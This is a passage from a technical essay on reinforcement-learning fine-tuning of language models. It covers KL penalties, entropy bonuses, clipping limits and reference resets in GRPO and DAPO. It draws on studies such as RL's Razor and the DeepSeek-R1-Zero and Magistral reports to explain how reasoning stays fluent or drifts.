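| GRPO, no KL penalty or bonus | Fell sharply early on and stayed low | Exploration stops too soon |
| KL penalty, β = 0.0001 | Reduced the collapse | Conservative and robust |
| DAPO's wider upper limit | Reduced the collapse | Conservative and robust |
| Entropy bonus that switches on below a target | Reduced the collapse | Flexible, but the target needs careful tuning |

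The final recipe combined the KL penalty with the wider limit, but the comparison tested entropy, not fluency. The penalty also used GRPO's estimate, which in effect penalises the reversed divergence and so contains no entropy term. This penalty maintains variety by raising the probability of tokens that the reference model uses more often than the policy does.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the resets contributed. When the team continued the first run without a reset, scores on a programming benchmark dropped suddenly, and a reset restored progress. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier updates, which could have helped by itself. In the third run, the policy began to repeat its answers and failed to stop, even with the KL penalty, so the team also penalised responses that didn't end properly.

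Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the divergence to zero, and the new reference includes everything the policy has learned so far, good and bad. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes but no longer keeps it near the original model. Mistral tried a smoother version, using a running average of the policy's weights as the reference, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit.

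### Practice in 2026

Several 2026 papers use DAPO's objective, which has neither a KL term nor an entropy term. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) applies it to understanding short video dramas, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) applies it to writing and fixing programs. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a new algorithm. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues at Apple, controls entropy more actively.

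| Source | KL penalty in the objective | How it maintains entropy | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Sparse Rewards* | None | Higher upper clipping limit | Encourages exploration |
| *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework* | None | Higher upper clipping limit | Allows a large update after a rare success, such as a working bug fix |
| *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* | None | Higher upper clipping limit | Gives improbable tokens more room to grow |
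| Petrenko and colleagues | None | Adjusts advantages or clipping limits to hold a target entropy | Runs with low entropy throughout training end with lower accuracy |
| *ReToolSQL* | β = 0.005, then 0.001 from step 40 and 0 from step 80 | KL penalty early in training | Prolongs exploration while accuracy is still improving |

None of the five adds an ordinary entropy bonus to the loss. The first three adopted a recipe that already lacked the KL penalty, so they are hardly independent evidence against it. *UloRL* (2025), a system for very long outputs, had done the same the year before. The reasons given by the first three concern clipping. These are also research projects, so they don't show what the largest developers do with their flagship models.

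*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) still warns that without the penalty, the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. Arguments for and against removing the penalty mostly concern exploration and stability, and they mention fluency mainly as something that could be lost.

### How far a model moves without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the drift in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. For each task, they trained some models with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They then tested all the models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

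The reward-trained models improved at the new tasks while their other scores hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but lost older abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses. The Magistral results resemble those of the reward-trained models. Training on mathematics and programming raised Magistral's instruction-following score from 86.8 to 87.4 and its score for calling external functions from 87.2 to 87.4.

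How much a model forgot depended on its divergence from the starting model on the new task, averaged over the starting model's outputs. A fitted curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The 96% figure that Lambert quotes comes from a toy experiment with a small image classifier.

To find out why reward training moved the model less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. Reinforcing only the policy's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, worked much like GRPO. SimPO behaved more like supervised fine-tuning and moved the model further. Meng and colleagues had found that SimPO's policies stayed close to their starting models, but in this experiment its training responses came from outside sources. Sampling from the policy itself kept the drift small. This kind of training can only reinforce what the policy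 writes, and early in training the policy writes almost nothing that the starting model would give a very low probability.

They also prove a theorem about this closeness. Suppose we draw responses from the starting model, discard the wrong ones and fit the policy to the rest. If the policy is flexible enough, it becomes

$$\pi^\dagger(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\sum_{y':\,r(y')=1}\pi_0(y')}\quad\text{when } r(y)=1$$

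and gives every other response probability zero. Of all the policies that always earn the reward, this one has the smallest KL divergence from π0. It is also the limit of the KL-penalised optimum, π0·exp(r/β)/Z, as β shrinks to zero. Training that starts from π0 can therefore end up where a vanishingly small KL penalty would have taken it, although π0 appears nowhere in the objective.

In the million-string example, 99% of this policy's output is fluent, compared with 0.01% under an entropy bonus, however small. Removing the KL penalty is therefore very different from replacing it with an entropy bonus. Many policies always earn the reward. Without a regularizer, the starting point determines which of them training reaches, whereas an entropy bonus favours the most spread-out one.

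The theorem assumes an idealised procedure in which each step fits the policy completely to the rewarded samples. It also assumes that if the model can represent two policies, it can represent any mixture of them, which isn't generally true of a neural network. An ordinary gradient step also favours correct responses that are already common. The reward changes each logit in proportion to π(a)A(a), so if two correct responses have probabilities of 40% and 10%, the first one's logit rises four times as much, and its lead grows.

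This departure from the theorem hurts diversity but probably helps fluency. In the million-string example, each fluent string starts out about a million times as probable as each non-fluent one, so a rewarded fluent string gets about a million times as much push as a rewarded non-fluent one. This fits the runs without a regularizer, where entropy collapses but the text remains readable.

The closest policy that solves hard problems may still be far from the starting model, and both DAPO's developers and Mistral saw their policies move far from it. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they tested only moderate-sized models and that larger ones might behave differently. They also didn't measure fluency. Their benchmarks would reveal widespread gibberish but not odd phrasing in the reasoning.

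### Clipping and the cost of garbled reasoning

Small updates help keep the policy near its starting point. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if an update changes no token's probability by more than the clipping limits allow, the entropy of the next-token distribution stays within the same limits. With DAPO's limits, this keeps the entropy between 0.8 and 1.28 times its previous value in one update.

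This bound limits only how fast the model can change, since twenty updates at the upper limit could raise entropy from 0.1 nats to the maximum for a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. Readable text doesn't require tight limits, either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a clipping value of 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of the finished model, which allows a token's probability to rise elevenfold in one update.

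Rounding can also change how the clipping limits act. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which on average makes increases in probability look larger than they are. Rare tokens then hit the upper limit too soon, and entropy falls faster. Some of the entropy collapse that developers counter with a regularizer may therefore come from rounding error, which full precision would fix.

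Rewarding only the final answer can indirectly help keep the reasoning readable. The checker scores only the answer, but the answer depends on the reasoning because the model generates each token based on the text before it. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time after readable reasoning and 5% of the time when its reasoning turns to gibberish. Garbled responses will then usually score below the average for the same prompt, and GRPO will make them less probable.

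This protection depends on whether unnatural text makes the model less likely to answer correctly. Gibberish in the middle of a calculation probably does. Filler words after the model has found the answer may not, and switching to another language that the model knows equally well may not either. In such cases the reward is the same for natural and unnatural text, and only the starting weights make natural text more likely.

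### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and readable reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model whose reasoning became hard to read. DeepSeek trained it directly from a pretrained model, without supervised examples, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning became less readable and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretrained model's multilingual training text, which was mainly in English and Chinese.

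R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.001), but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. As with NVIDIA's resets, any habit the policy had developed by then became part of the next reference. R1-Zero therefore shows that a penalty toward a moving reference can fail to keep text natural, but it doesn't show what happens without a penalty.

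The reasoning was unreadable partly because DeepSeek deliberately left it unconstrained. Its researchers thought that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. A KL penalty toward the pretrained model would have discouraged any unusual reasoning, whether or not it led to more correct answers.

DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when training the finished model, DeepSeek-R1. This reward is the fraction of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, so reasoning with a tenth of its words in another language loses 0.1 points. DeepSeek reports that the reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. The reward captures only a small part of what a reference model learns about natural text, since scrambled English scores as well as a clear English sentence.

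Mistral had the same problem in early experiments without a KL penalty. The responses mixed English, Chinese and Russian words but were still coherent. To reduce the mixing, Mistral translated a tenth of the English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 points to the reward when a classifier found that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. A correct answer earned 0.9 points, so mixing languages would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 11 percentage points. The model then rarely switched languages. Its accuracy on translated AIME problems was between 63.7% and 69.3%, compared with 73.6% in English, and Mistral suggests that constraining the language of the reasoning may be one cause of the lower accuracy.

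These cases concern the reasoning, and other measures protect the final answer. Mistral's prompt asks for a separate, concise summary after the reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with a helpfulness reward model that assessed only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, and a safety reward model that assessed both the reasoning and the summary. A user who sees only the summary could find such a model fluent even if its reasoning had drifted.

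### The starting model as a reference

All the models in this section had learned to write before reward training began. Some had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which moves the starting point closer to the text developers want. To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style before reward training. According to the outside study *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these examples were R1-Zero's reasoning, which people had filtered and corrected.

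The success of Magistral and DAPO therefore shows that fluent text doesn't require a KL penalty in the objective. Fluency still depended on information about natural text, which came from the starting weights. Sampling from the policy preserved that information, because training mostly chose among texts that the model would already write. An entropy bonus partly bypasses this protection by raising the probability of tokens that the policy never samples.

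The starting weights influence training, but they don't pull the policy back once it changes. If a policy picks up an odd habit that doesn't lower its reward, nothing in the objective discourages the habit, and every later sample comes from the changed policy. Jacob and colleagues saw a similar drift in Diplomacy, where long self-play from a human-imitating policy produced a program that predicted human moves poorly. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference would penalize such a habit for as long as it lasted. Developers have reason to omit that penalty for competition mathematics, where people mostly care about the answer. The case for a fixed reference is stronger when people need to read the reasoning, or when the reward comes from a model that scores strange text too highly.
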